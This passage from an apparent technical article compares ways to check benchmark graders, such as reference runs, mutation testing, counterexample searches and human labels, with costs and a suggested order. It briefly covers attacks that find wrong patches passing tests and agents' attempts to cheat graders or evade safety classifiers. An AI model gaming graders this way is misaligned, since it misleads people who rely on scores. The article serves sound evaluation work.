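Two checks also gave very different results for DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tests by hand. Zhang and colleagues deleted one block of changes at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still earned full marks. Rajan's short attacks found wrong patches on only 9 of 112 tasks.

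The deletion check starts from a working solution and tries deleting each block in turn, whereas the attacker had to write a whole patch in one attempt. The standards of proof also differ. Rajan counted a patch only if it failed a further test that the reference passed. Zhang and colleagues treated a patch as incomplete if a block was missing, although some blocks may not matter to the task as described.

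### Planted faults and human labels

A third comparison concerns one set of graders that its developers tested with planted faults and then with human labels. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes 3,000 tasks in which an agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of a piece of scientific software. The graders compare the program's output with the software's.

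The developers first used planted faults to adjust the graders. They then froze the settings and made new wrong outputs, along with new correct ones that differed from the reference. Two people judged 200 of these outputs without seeing the intended labels or the graders' verdicts, and the developers had the two judges' disagreements settled.

| Exemplars | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
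| Cases used to adjust the graders | 0 of 28,808 | 0 of 7,065 |
| New cases, by their intended labels | 3 of 800 (0.4%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| 200 of the new cases, by human labels | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

The graders accepted none of the 28,808 wrong outputs, which is unsurprising because the developers had adjusted the graders on those same cases. If the outputs had been a random sample, the rule of three would put the false-accept rate below about 0.01%. The rate on new cases was more than 30 times that.

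The human labels also differed from the intended ones in 4 of the 200 cases (2%), which is higher than either error rate measured with the intended labels. When a grader is this accurate, errors in the exemplars' labels can matter more than the grader's own mistakes.

All six false rejects in the new cases were 3D shapes. The graders rejected 6 of 24 correct shapes because each described the same surface with a different arrangement of triangles. That is a false-reject rate of 25% for 3D shapes, compared with 1.5% overall. None of the three rows measures errors on agents' real submissions, since the developers made every exemplar by altering a reference output.

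### What each check costs and needs

| Check | Main cost | Needs a reference solution? | Needs a task that runs? | Suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and empty attempt | Machine time | Only for the reference half | Yes, for code and agent tasks | Test suites |
| Mutation testing | Examining the survivors | Yes, or another correct output | For changed programs, but not for changed output files | Test suites, answer checkers and rubrics |
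| Search for counterexamples | Model calls, and proving that accepted outputs are wrong | Not to search, but often to prove an output wrong | Yes, for code and agent tasks | Test suites, safety classifiers and reward functions |
| Human labels | Skilled people's time | No | No, if the outputs already exist | Model judges and safety classifiers |

Running the reference and an empty attempt takes so little compute that both checks can be repeated constantly. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, both run automatically after every change to a task.

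The time mutation testing takes depends on how the mutants run. For KernelBench, Du and colleagues cut the time to compile one mutant from about 200 seconds to 0.084 seconds. Compiling their 10,303 mutants one after another would take about 24 days at the slower speed and about 15 minutes at the faster one. Corrupting a finished output file takes almost no time, but someone still has to decide which accepted mutants are really wrong.

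The model calls for a basic search cost little. Rajan spent $14.36, or about 29 cents per task, on three attack runs against 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on comparing the passing patches with the reference. An agent that works for an hour on each task costs much more.

People's time is usually the largest expense. The 404 hours spent on SWE-bench Pro V2 come to about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits flagged. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on LessWrong, reports an average of three hours of human review per task for Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 267 hours for its 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of those tasks still needed repair.

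The best use of these hours depends on the grader. For a maths answer checker, submitting the answer key reveals little, but a tester can write equivalent answers and near misses in minutes. A model judge that scores essays may have no reference, so most of the evidence has to come from human labels, with planted defects to show what the judge misses. A safety classifier has no reference solution either. It needs labels made under its own policy, and testing with attacks if people have a reason to evade it. For a reward function, search and labelling have to continue during training because the outputs of the model being trained change.

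### An order of use

For a grader with a reference solution, the following order avoids most wasted work.

1. Run the reference and an empty attempt.
2. Have someone solve the task from its description, without seeing the reference, and run that solution too.
3. Run correct rewrites and planted faults, and repair the grader.
4. Attack the repaired grader, and repair it again.
5. Have people label a random sample of real outputs, and measure the finished grader's error rates.

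The early steps come first because the later ones depend on them. If the reference fails, nobody can interpret the mutation score. If the reference is wrong, as in the median task, mutants and attacks will have the wrong labels. An independent solution that leaves out the −1s would differ from the reference on the list 4, −1, 6, prompting someone to ask which is right. The independent solution might also print "2.0". This step takes a person's time, but much less than labelling a large sample.

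A test of a grader should include correct rewrites as well as planted faults, because changing the grader to catch more faults can also make it reject correct work. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents that trade digital tokens, generates both from its 213 reference solutions. The faults include unauthorised payments, and the correct rewrites include swapping two transactions that don't affect each other. Of the 1,357 planted faults, 552 are of kinds that an agent could commit with the tools it has. The rest involve actions that the tools or the surrounding software would block, so a tester should report results for the two groups separately.

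The case for planting faults before attacking is weaker. The main reasons to do so are that planted faults take less work to make and that repairing the gaps they reveal frees the attacker to look for others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the two checks found different faults, so a tester would have needed both, whichever came first.

Labelling a large sample comes last because each repair changes the grader's error rates. Keeping the agents' outputs lets a repaired grader score old attempts without running the agents again. Terminal-Bench, for example, saves the files from each attempt and grades them in a separate container.

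Terminal-Bench follows a broadly similar order. Snorkel AI lists automatic checks of the files, an automated review against 35 criteria, runs of the reference solution and an empty attempt, trials with strong agents, attempts to cheat, and human review. A few tasks passed all of these and were still impossible to solve as written. In some, the description didn't match the grader, and in others, the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution assumed. The reviewer found these tasks later by studying the hardest ones in the finished set.

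One objection to a fixed order is that it wastes effort when one error matters far more than the other. Suppose a developer is testing a filter for weapon-making instructions and has 40 hours of expert time, enough to label 800 messages at three minutes each. If 1% are harmful, the sample will contain about 8 harmful messages. Even if the filter catches all 8, its missed-harm rate could be as high as 31%. The developer would learn more about missed harm by spending most of those hours on attacks and on collecting harmful examples.

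For a benchmark of unsolved research problems, false rejects may matter more than false accepts, because a false reject could hide the first correct solution any model produces. The developer should therefore put more effort into testing the grader on varied correct answers and reading failed attempts.

The objection is right about the last three steps, whose order and size should depend on which error does more harm. It is weaker for the first two, because a broken setup or a wrong reference can spoil the results of every later check. A safety classifier has no reference to run, but its developer can start similarly, by agreeing on the policy and trying a few messages whose labels nobody disputes.
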